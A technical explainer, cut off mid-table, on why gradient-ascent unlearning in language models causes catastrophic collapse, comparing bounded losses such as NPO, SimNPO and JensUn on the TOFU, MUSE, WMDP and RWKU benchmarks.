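# Catastrophic forgetting in language model unlearning: why penalising every token damages general ability

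## What is unlearning, and what does it mean for a model to collapse?

Machine unlearning means removing chosen material from a model that has already learned it. In a large language model, the material might be one person's biography, the text of a novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. The cleanest method is to delete the documents from the training data and retrain from scratch, but for models with billions of parameters this is too expensive to do for every request. Most methods therefore fine-tune the existing model, which means training it a little further, to make the unwanted text less likely. The forget set contains the texts whose content should be removed, and the retain set contains the texts on which the model should behave as before.

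The damage from unlearning tends to spread beyond the targeted facts. A model fine-tuned to forget a few biographies may also lose facts about other people, and in bad cases it writes only gibberish. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) named this catastrophic collapse, a fast, broad loss of general ability during unlearning.

People want unlearning for three main reasons, and each sets a different standard of success. The oldest is privacy, because models can memorise personal data, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted. Copyright came next, and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites lawsuits over books in training data as a motive for the work. The third reason is safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model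 without hazardous knowledge has nothing dangerous to reveal, even when a user tricks it past its refusals. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) holds that for copyright it may be enough if the model no longer recites the text, while hazardous knowledge must be removed entirely. No method in that survey achieves full removal.

### From a sentence to a gradient step

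A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Take an invented sentence about an invented author, "Odile Marrek grew up in Lisbon.", and suppose that each word, and the full stop, is one token. After "Odile Marrek grew up in", the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

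$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a simplified example, a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and assigns logits of 3 to "Lisbon", 1 to "Porto", 1 to "Madrid" and 0 to "the". Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of about 76, 10, 10 and 4 per cent. The probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so if one token loses probability, others must gain it.

Training needs a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "Lisbon" a probability of 76 per cent and "Lisbon" came next, the loss is 0.28. The loss is zero at 100 per cent and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss on a whole text is the sum or the average over its tokens.

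The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With respect to the logits, it is $p_i - 1$ for the token that came next and $p_i$ for every other token. In the example, that gives −0.24 for "Lisbon" and +0.10 for "Porto". Ordinary training, called gradient descent, steps against the gradient, so it raises the logit of "Lisbon" and lowers the others. Reversing the sign lowers the logit of "Lisbon" instead. One reversed step of size 1, applied directly to the four logits, reduces the probability of "Lisbon" from 76 to 69 per cent.

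Real training cannot adjust logits one by one, though. It changes the model's weights, which also produce the logits for every other sentence the model processes. A training step meant to change predictions about Odile Marrek can therefore also change predictions about everybody else.

### Forgetting by accident and forgetting on purpose

Psychologists found a version of this problem long before language models. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, trained a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. According to French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the network lost the ones after learning the twos. McCloskey and Cohen then ran a test closer to a classic human memory experiment, and the network again forgot abruptly, whereas people forget gradually. Roger Ratcliff later found the same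 in networks of other types and sizes. The problem became known as catastrophic forgetting. A 2024 review, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to add new skills without losing old ones.

In all that work, forgetting is a side effect. The loss covers only the new task, so the weights drift away from values that the old task needed. Fine-tuning a chatbot on Odile Marrek's biography could erode its knowledge of another author in the same way. But every step of such training still pulls the model towards real English sentences, and the pull weakens as the model's predictions improve.

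Unlearning with a reversed loss deliberately lowers the probability of certain text. That text is ordinary English, made mostly of words any model needs, and the loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Accidental forgetting happens at the same time, because the model's other abilities depend on the same weights. So when an unlearned model fails at something unrelated, the failure alone doesn't show whether training pushed against that ability or only failed to maintain it.

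### The objective, and an early hope

Nearly all the methods discussed here minimise a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets how much the second part counts. The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with the sum over tokens written out,

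$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, such as a question about where Odile Marrek grew up, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer given the tokens before it. Minimising this loss pushes the answer's probability towards zero. The logarithm then falls towards minus infinity, so the loss has no minimum at which to stop. Gradient ascent is used because it should remove the knowledge that descent put in, but Shankar and colleagues argue, from their reading of the literature, that it follows a new path instead of retracing the original training, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

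A popular explanation for collapse is that the sum in the formula gives every token the same weight. "Grew", "up" and "in" count as much as "Lisbon", although only "Lisbon" carries the fact, so the method seems to penalise ordinary English along with the biography. This is plausible but still only a hypothesis. The formula also has no lower bound, works through a softmax, and changes weights that other sentences use, and any of these might cause the damage even without the penalty on common words. Equal weight also doesn't mean equal gradients. If the model already predicts a token with 99 per cent probability, the gradient on that token's own logit has a magnitude of only 0.01, compared with 0.24 for "Lisbon". The gradient on a common word grows as its probability falls.

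A retain loss usually takes one of two forms, and Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried both in *TOFU*. The first is the ordinary training loss on retain texts. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the updated model's predictions on those texts have moved from the original model's. The two-part recipe can also use internal activations instead of output probabilities. RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction while keeping its activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values.

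Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, acknowledged that specialists considered gradient ascent a coarse tool, but expected a language model's huge capacity to let it tolerate updates that would ruin a small classifier. In a preliminary run, they applied plain gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to remove harmful answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful samples had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped giving them at around 1,000 batches. By then, it also failed on ordinary prompts. When asked which language all Europeans speak, it repeatedly output the word "Answer" and some formatting marks.

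Yao and colleagues responded by adding a KL term on normal text and a term that trains the model to give random, unrelated answers to the harmful prompts. In their tests with the KL term, the quality of answers to normal prompts stayed close to the original. When Li and colleagues ran the same method on Zephyr-7B, a model more than five times as large, the conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the bottom of the scale, while accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell only from 63.7 to 59.5 per cent. Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and better tuning might have helped it, but the model's larger size gave no evident protection.

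### Four benchmarks

TOFU is the most controlled of the common tests. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on the full set. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the experimenters know that the model learned about them only from the fine-tuning data, and they can use little compute to train a reference model on data that leaves out the forgotten ones.

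MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half of the benchmark and the Harry Potter novels in the other. It tests whether the model still recites the text, whether it can answer questions about it, whether an outsider could detect that the model was trained on it, and how well the model does on retained material. It also tests larger forget sets and a series of removal requests.

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 of them. An unlearning method should lower a model's accuracy on these questions to 25 per cent, which is chance with four options, without changing its scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation.

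The unlearning targets in *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) are 200 famous people whom models know from their original training. The researchers supply no forget texts, so the model first has to write its own passages about the person. They then test the model with 13,131 questions about the targets, some phrased as attacks, and 11,379 about neighbouring facts. If the target is Stephen King, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who acted in the film.

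These remain the standard tests. In 2026 *UnlearningSoup* (2026) used WMDP and MUSE, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) used TOFU with its original two scores.

### How the scores work, and how gibberish can pass

TOFU's score for general ability, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers. They come from three sets of questions, which cover the retained authors, real authors, and facts about the world. For each set, TOFU measures the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones. A single very low value greatly lowers the harmonic mean. If eight of the numbers are 0.8 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

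Forget quality is stranger, because it is a p-value. It starts from the truth ratio, which for a question $q$ is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The denominator holds the probability of a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true answer, such as "Lisbon is where Odile Marrek grew up". The numerator averages over a set $A$ of wrong answers built on the same template, with Porto or Madrid in place of Lisbon, and the exponents correct for length. A model that has learned the fact has a low ratio. If a model was never trained on text about Odile Marrek, it should have little tendency to favour Lisbon, so its ratio should lie closer to 1.

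No fixed value of the ratio shows that a model has forgotten, because two models that never saw the forget set would give the same answer different probabilities if they were trained from different random starting points. Maini and colleagues therefore compare distributions. They compute the ratio on every forget question for both the unlearned model and the reference model, then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference between the unlearned model and one that never learned the forget set. For a model that had learned everything, the p-value on the 20-author set was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

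The score measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the amount of knowledge left over. That evidence depends on the number of questions, so the same gap looks far worse on the largest forget set, which has 400 questions, than on the smallest, which has 40. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also found that the result changes a good deal depending on whether the reference is the paraphrased or the original answer.

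A broken model can also score well on forget quality. The score depends on the ratio between the probabilities a model gives to wrong and right answers, so a model that gives every answer about Odile Marrek a very low probability may still have a ratio typical of a model that never learned the facts. In the gradient ascent run that Zhang and colleagues used to illustrate collapse, on ten TOFU authors, utility fell quickly to zero while forget quality rose and then fell. Someone who stopped the run when forget quality was high and checked nothing else would have reported a success. Maini and colleagues saw gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even in runs that used retain data. When asked about an author's career, one of their models named a plausible book series and then repeated the word "running".

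MUSE shows the same thing more bluntly. Its two memorisation scores measure the overlap between the model's output and the true text or answer, and gibberish overlaps with nothing. On the news articles, Lee and colleagues report:

| Model | Reciting the text | Answering questions about it | Answering questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
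| After gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The middle row is the proper target. A model that never read an article can still guess some of its wording, so a zero for reciting is a symptom of damage, even though lower scores count as better on the benchmark. The collapsed model also only narrowly failed the privacy test, scoring 5.2 when the acceptable range is −5 to 5. Lee and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass in which the last column fell below the retrained model's 55.0, so the drop to zero must have happened within one pass over the forget set.

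On WMDP, a model that picks letters at random gets the ideal forgetting score, which is why the other two scores matter. Those two do not always fall together. The Zephyr model that fell to 1.00 on MT-Bench still got 44.7 per cent on MMLU, down from 58.1 but far above chance. To score a multiple-choice question, the tester only checks which of four letters has the highest logit, and a model can still rank the letters fairly well after it has lost the ability to write a paragraph. RWKU also checks the writing itself by measuring how varied the word sequences are. This detects endless repetition, but random words would score well.

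Gradient ascent does not always make a model collapse. Jin and colleagues used it to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn one famous person at a time. The score on questions about that person fell from 79.6 to 41.9 and the score on neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 79.0, but MMLU fell only from 65.7 to 64.9 and measured fluency hardly changed. The model began to collapse when they had it unlearn thirty people at once.

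## Why does gradient ascent go on damaging the model after the target is forgotten?

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on the tokens that a model has already forgotten. At each position in a forget text it lowers $\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token that comes next in that text. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad (i \neq y).$$

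These are the logit gradients of ordinary training with the sign reversed, so a step of gradient ascent lowers the target's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$. That push changes as the token becomes less likely:

| Probability of the target token | Prediction loss | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

Each step of gradient ascent lowers $p_y$, which makes the next push stronger, so the push grows towards 1 and stays there. At the same $p_y$, ordinary training pushes the same logit upwards equally hard, but this raises $p_y$, so the push fades.

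*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started its TOFU experiments from a model that gave the forget answers a probability of about 0.99 per token. The push on such a token is weak at first (top of the table) but can grow a hundredfold during a run, which may be why the damage often appears suddenly after early steps that do little harm.

In the four-token example, "Lisbon" starts at 76 per cent. Seven reversed steps of size 1, applied directly to the logits, bring it below 1 per cent, and for most purposes the model has forgotten the fact. Another thirteen steps lower the logit of "Lisbon" by 13 more units, about three times as far as the first seven did, and take its probability to roughly 4 × 10⁻¹¹. In a real model, those thirteen steps would cause almost no further forgetting, but they would also change weights that other sentences use.

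The objective has no minimum, so each extra step still improves it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that training can always raise the loss further, either by lowering the target's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. Yao and colleagues saw a loss of 60 in their early run, which for a single token would mean a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran gradient ascent on a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters and measured the loss on answers the model was meant to retain. That loss reached the hundreds within about ten steps. A model that gave all 128,000 or so tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 12 per token, so a loss in the hundreds would mean confident wrong predictions. The speed may not be typical, since this was an illustrative run that started from a model another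 unlearning method had already altered. They also measured a model utility of 0.000 after gradient ascent, and they left the method out of their main comparison because it never converges.

### How fast the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues attribute collapse to this steady push, which they explain using a linear classifier. The classifier has one weight vector $\theta_l$ for each class and predicts $\text{softmax}(\theta x)$ for an input $x$. When gradient ascent trains it to forget that $x_i$ belongs to class $l$, the gradient with respect to $\theta_l$ is $(1 - p_l)\,x_i$. Once the classifier has forgotten the label, $p_l$ is close to zero and the gradient is close to $x_i$. Every further step subtracts nearly the same vector, so the weights keep moving at a nearly constant speed until training stops.

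Their main theorem compares this drift with that of Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), the loss they propose as a replacement. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the change in the logit of forget example $i$ after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ on $n$ examples. Up to constants, the proof shows that

$$|\Delta z_i| \approx \frac{\eta t}{n} \ \text{ for gradient ascent}, \qquad |\Delta z_i| \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\eta t}{n}\right) \ \text{ for NPO},$$

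where $\beta$ is a setting of NPO. If $\beta$ and all the constants are 1, then by the time gradient ascent has moved a logit by 10, 100 and 1,000 units, NPO has moved it by about 2.4, 4.6 and 6.9. Neither method ever stops, but NPO slows down so much that the difference soon becomes enormous.

The theorem holds in a narrow setting. The model is a two-class logistic regression with a single layer of weights, trained by plain gradient descent without a retain loss. There can be no more forget examples than input dimensions, and the inputs must be nearly at right angles to one another, which removes most of the interference through which unlearning one example could harm another. The distance in the theorem counts only changes in the predictions on the forget examples, so the result describes how far the model moves and doesn't cover harm to retained text.

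In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,000 retain examples and 200 forget examples from overlapping random distributions, then ran each unlearning method for 2,000 steps. They compared the results with a classifier trained on the retain examples alone. Gradient ascent and NPO both came very close to this classifier on the forget examples within 1,200 steps. On the retain examples, gradient ascent then kept moving away from it, even with a retain loss, whereas NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and levelled off.

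### Negative Preference Optimization

NPO comes from direct preference optimization, a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It treats the forget text as the rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

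where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning. The ratio can't fall below zero, so neither can the loss. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 1 while the answer has its original probability. It falls to 0.18 when the probability is 10 per cent of the original, and to 0.02 at 1 per cent. With a smaller $\beta$, the weight falls more slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.77 when the probability is 1 per cent of the original, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. In the four-token example, twenty steps with $\beta = 1$ leave "Lisbon" at about 2 per cent.

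The probabilities in the weight are those of the whole answer, each calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A twenty-token answer falls to 1 per cent of its original probability when each token loses only about a fifth of its own. The same happens if "Lisbon" alone falls to 1 per cent of its starting probability. The weight for the whole answer then drops to 0.02, which also shrinks the push on "grew", "up" and "in". Yin and colleagues observe that strongly suppressing one informative token makes the gradient fade for the whole answer, including its easy tokens.

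Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, counting a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they removed two authors, gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. With ten authors, only versions of NPO passed 0.05. With twenty, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility. They also made the model forget 50 and 90 per cent of the authors while keeping utility above 0.55, but had to multiply the retain loss by 5 and 12 respectively.

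Stopping gradient ascent early would be simpler, but in these experiments the right time to stop varied from case to case with no visible pattern. A method whose forget quality rises and then stays level is easier to work with.

Like gradient ascent, NPO weights every token within an answer equally, because a single $W$ multiplies them all, yet it usually avoids complete collapse. Equal weighting, the popular explanation of collapse, therefore can't be enough to destroy a model by itself. Gradient ascent's push never fades, and this must account for much of the difference. The damage that remains under NPO may still come from penalising ordinary words.

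However, the theorem doesn't apply directly to these runs, because Zhang and colleagues trained the language models with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. A fading gradient therefore shortens AdamW's steps less than those of plain gradient descent. When the objective includes a retain loss, a fading forget gradient also helps by giving the retain loss more influence on the direction of each step.

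### Measuring the harm to retained text

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, estimate the harm at each step of training. They call their measure the G-effect, short for gradient effect. It compares the gradient of the unlearning loss with the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss $\mathcal{R}$ on a set of texts $D$:

$$e = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(D;\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

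The G-effect $e$ is the dot product of two gradients, the sum over all weights of one gradient's entry times the other's. A small unlearning step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on $D$ by about $-\eta e$, so a negative G-effect means that the model gets worse at predicting $D$, which is the aim if $D$ is the forget set but damage if $D$ is retained text. For example, if a model has only two weights, with a retained-text gradient of (2, −1) and an unlearning gradient of (−3, 1), the dot product is −7, and a step of size 0.01 raises the loss on retained text by about 0.07.

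Wang and colleagues computed the G-effect for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as it unlearned 5 per cent of the TOFU authors over about 60 steps. In the first 20 steps, gradient ascent could harm the forget set more than retained text. Between steps 20 and 40, the G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the G-effect on retained text fell on a similar scale. The G-effect measures the harm done at each step, so later values were close to zero even though the earlier harm remained.

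The late decline in the G-effect is compatible with the $1 - p$ rule, which predicts that the push on a forgotten token stays near its maximum. The G-effect also depends on how strongly the weights influence the logits and on the gradient of the retained text, and either can change when a model breaks down. The G-effect did stay large in the output layer, which turns the last internal activations into logits. Wang and colleagues suggest that this layer was rescaling its outputs in a way that further lowered the unbounded loss.

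Among the layers before it, the effect was largest in the first eleven. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that gradient ascent distorts general knowledge, which earlier research places in the shallow layers. The measurement alone doesn't establish that, because a dot product is larger wherever the gradients are larger, whatever a layer stores.

The G-effect is also an approximation that assumes small steps, ignores the curvature of the loss, and uses prediction loss to measure knowledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each of these simplifications could make it misleading. A measure built for small steps is least reliable while the model is collapsing, so the direction and timing of the effect are more trustworthy than its exact size.

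### Do the gradients explode?

To explain the plunge, Wang and colleagues rewrite the gradient of gradient ascent as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

They call $1/p$ the inverse-confidence term and consider it the main cause of excessive unlearning. The term grows as a token becomes less likely, and it passed 10¹⁷ around step 30. By their account, gradient ascent therefore concentrates on the tokens that need no more unlearning. Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, also describes the gradients of gradient ascent as exploding when the model's confidence is low.

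The diagnosis is right about where the push goes, but the factor of 10¹⁷ exaggerates its strength, because the other factor, $\nabla_\theta\, p$, shrinks as $p$ falls. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the target's own logit is $p(1 - p)$, and multiplying it by $1/p$ gives $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1. The inverse-confidence term and the $1 - p$ rule therefore describe the same push, the first as a derivative with respect to the probability and the second with respect to the logit.

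Gradients can still grow in earlier layers. The gradient for a weight is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits times the sensitivity of the logits to that weight, and this sensitivity can increase as the other weights get larger. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that pure gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss can make both weights and gradients diverge in multilayer feedforward networks. It proposes passing the weights of an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, through a bounded function so that they can't grow without limit.

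Gradient ascent can also make a model collapse without exploding gradients, if enough updates of limited size accumulate. In their benchmark runs, Wang and colleagues capped the size of every gradient at 1, but gradient ascent still reduced utility to zero when the forget set held 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. With 1 per cent, utility fell only from 0.63 to 0.54. Each run made five passes through its forget set, so the 5 per cent run had about five times as many steps as the 1 per cent run, as well as more facts to remove. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the collapse.

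### Brakes for single tokens

Wang and colleagues derive two remedies that weaken the push on each token separately. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's term in the loss by $p^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives the token. If the weight is held constant within each step, the push becomes $p^{\alpha}(1 - p)$. For the 5 per cent task they set $\alpha$ to 5, which makes the push 0.059 at a probability of 0.9, 0.016 at 0.5, and about 10⁻¹⁰ at 0.01. In effect, training on a token almost ends once its probability falls below 0.5. They describe this as a kind of early stopping.

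Token-wise NPO keeps the form of NPO's weight but computes it separately for each token, using that token's probability before and after unlearning. Forgetting a name therefore no longer reduces the penalty on the rest of its sentence, and the penalty on a common word shrinks when that word's own probability falls.

On the 5 per cent task, every method also used a KL retain term. The table gives utility and extraction strength, which is higher when the model can complete a text from a shorter opening.

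| Llama-2-7B | Utility | Extraction strength, retained text | Extraction strength, forget text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent reduced the model's utility to zero, while weighted gradient ascent, which limits each token's effect on the update, caused no measurable loss. But the second column shows harm that the utility score doesn't measure, since even the two best methods reduced the model's extraction strength on retained text by about 40 per cent.

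TOFU's forget quality metric ranks the methods differently. None came close to passing, NPO did best, and token-wise NPO scored no better than the model before unlearning. Some disagreement is natural, because Wang and colleagues aim to remove as much knowledge as possible, while forget quality measures how closely a model resembles one that never saw the data. They say the disagreement needs further study. NPO's forget quality was also poor here, but it was good in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who trained for ten passes instead of five. Scores from separate studies are hard to compare, even for the same method on the same benchmark.

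Wang and colleagues looked at the weights in token-wise NPO and found no reliable concentration on names and dates. In a sentence about an author who had won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", pieces of "illustrious" and "Irwin" got small weights, while the word "his" got a fairly large one. The method therefore didn't preserve the model's utility by cleanly separating facts from ordinary words.

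### SimNPO and other bounded losses

The weight $W$ does not slow NPO at the start of training, because the model begins as an exact copy of the reference model and $W$ is 1 for every forget example. Fan and colleagues found that most weights stayed near 1 throughout the first pass, when NPO behaves much like gradient ascent and the model loses utility quickly. They also criticise the use of the reference model as a baseline, because NPO lowers each answer's probability relative to its original value, even if that value was already low. In their tests, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget answers and 0.81 on the longer half.

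Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and adjusts for the length $|y|$ of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\Big)\Big].$$

The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so length alone no longer triggers the brake. The gradient also has a factor of $1/|y|$, so a perfectly memorised answer of twenty tokens starts with a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 under NPO.

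When Fan and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the TOFU authors, gradient ascent alone reduced the model's utility from 0.62 to zero. With a retain loss, utility fell only to 0.56, close to the 0.58 for SimNPO and 0.57 for NPO, which use bounded losses. On this task, then, adding a retain loss to gradient ascent was enough to prevent a collapse in utility. The bounded losses made much more difference to forgetting. Forget quality was 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO, but about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for gradient ascent with the retain loss.

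The retain loss that was sufficient on TOFU gave almost no protection on the Harry Potter half of MUSE, which uses real books. Gradient ascent with a retain loss reduced the score for questions on retained material from 67.0 to 0.1, while NPO reduced it to 23.7 and SimNPO to 48.3. Weakening the updates as the target is forgotten, as NPO and SimNPO do, clearly helped, but even SimNPO lost more than a quarter of the score.

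Yang's CE-U takes the model's current prediction at each position, sets the probability of the unwanted token to zero, rescales the rest, and trains the model towards the resulting distribution. The push on the unwanted token's logit is then $p$, the token's probability, instead of the $1 - p$ of gradient ascent, so it is strong at first and fades as the token becomes less likely. Without any retain loss, Yang kept utility at 0.61 when a Llama 2 model unlearned 5 per cent of the authors. But forget quality was only 0.002, and when asked where one of the forgotten authors was born, the model repeated the words "Honorable member" over and over.

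The size of the push in the first few steps also matters. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train the model to reply "No idea" to forget questions, and they compare two losses for doing so. One is the KL divergence from the refusal, which amounts to ordinary training on those words. The other, used in their method JensUn, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average and has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If the model gives the refusal token a probability of $q$, the total push on the logits, counting every token, is

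$$2(1 - q) \ \text{ for KL}, \qquad q(1 - q)\log\frac{1 + q}{q} \ \text{ for Jensen–Shannon}.$$

Before unlearning, a refusal is very unlikely. At $q = 0.001$, the KL push is about 2.0, while the Jensen–Shannon push is about 0.007, nearly 300 times smaller. The retain loss has no gradient at first because the model hasn't changed yet, so it doesn't oppose the first large KL steps. In the experiments, KL training caused an early drop in the quality of the model's general answers, and later training never reversed it. With JensUn, the forget and retain gradients stayed balanced and quality remained stable.

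The KL loss in this comparison has a minimum of zero, and its gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes likely, but it still did lasting damage. A loss with a minimum can therefore harm a model if its first steps are too large, as Fan and colleagues also found with NPO.

Most of these losses slow training down but never quite stop it. The loss in *BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy of a prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Once the entropy reaches a threshold of $\tau \log V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, the gradient is exactly zero. If $\tau$ were 0.5 and the vocabulary had 128,000 tokens, training at a position would stop when the prediction was as uncertain as an even choice among about 360 tokens.

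### What a bounded loss leaves unchanged

NPO limits how far the model's weights move, but it doesn't control which abilities that movement damages. Its gradient on a forget text is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a single number. From the same starting point, a plain gradient step on that text would therefore change the weights in the same direction under both methods, and NPO's step would only be shorter. If that direction weakens the model's grammar or its knowledge of another author, NPO weakens them too, but more slowly.

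When a batch contains several forget texts, the weights change how much each text contributes to the update. Wang and colleagues found that NPO tends to give more weight to examples that do little harm to retained text, though with many exceptions. At $\beta = 1$, some of the most harmful examples had weights between 0.4 and 0.6. Token-wise weights can change the direction of the update even for a single text, but they don't reliably pick out the informative words. Wang and colleagues' improved losses still harmed retained text, and they warn that even small amounts of harm add up over many steps. They recommend keeping a retain term. *Unlearners Can Lie* is more critical and groups NPO with gradient ascent as a cause of uncontrolled optimisation and severe loss of utility.

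Yin and colleagues compared many methods, each with a retain loss, on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had to unlearn 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. Four of these methods are relevant here. The last column averages four measures of what the model still remembers, so lower values mean it has forgotten more.

| Method | Does the push fade? | Utility | Remaining knowledge of the forget set |
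|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | No | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| NPO | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| JensUn | Yes | 0.58 | 0.71 |

NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets the target, but NPO still kept less utility than gradient ascent with a retain loss, so a shrinking gradient doesn't guarantee higher utility. SimNPO and JensUn kept the most utility but also left the most target knowledge in place, so part of their advantage may come from doing less unlearning.

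## Where does the probability taken from a penalised token go?

Most of the losses described so far lower the probability of forget texts without specifying what should replace them. When a loss penalises a token, the probability taken from it tends to go to the token that was already the most likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the penalised token was already unlikely, and then even unpenalised tokens can lose probability.

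A single step of gradient ascent is enough to show it. Suppose that after "Odile Marrek grew up in" a model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.60, "Porto" 0.30, "Madrid" 0.05 and "the" 0.05. A step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, lowers the penalised token's logit by $1 - p$ and raises every other logit by that token's own $p$. Adding a number to a logit multiplies the token's share by $e$ to the power of that number, and softmax then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If the penalised token is "the", the step looks like this:

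| Token | Before | Change in logit | Share before rescaling | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.60 × 1.822 = 1.093 | 0.70 |
| Porto | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.30 × 1.350 = 0.405 | 0.26 |
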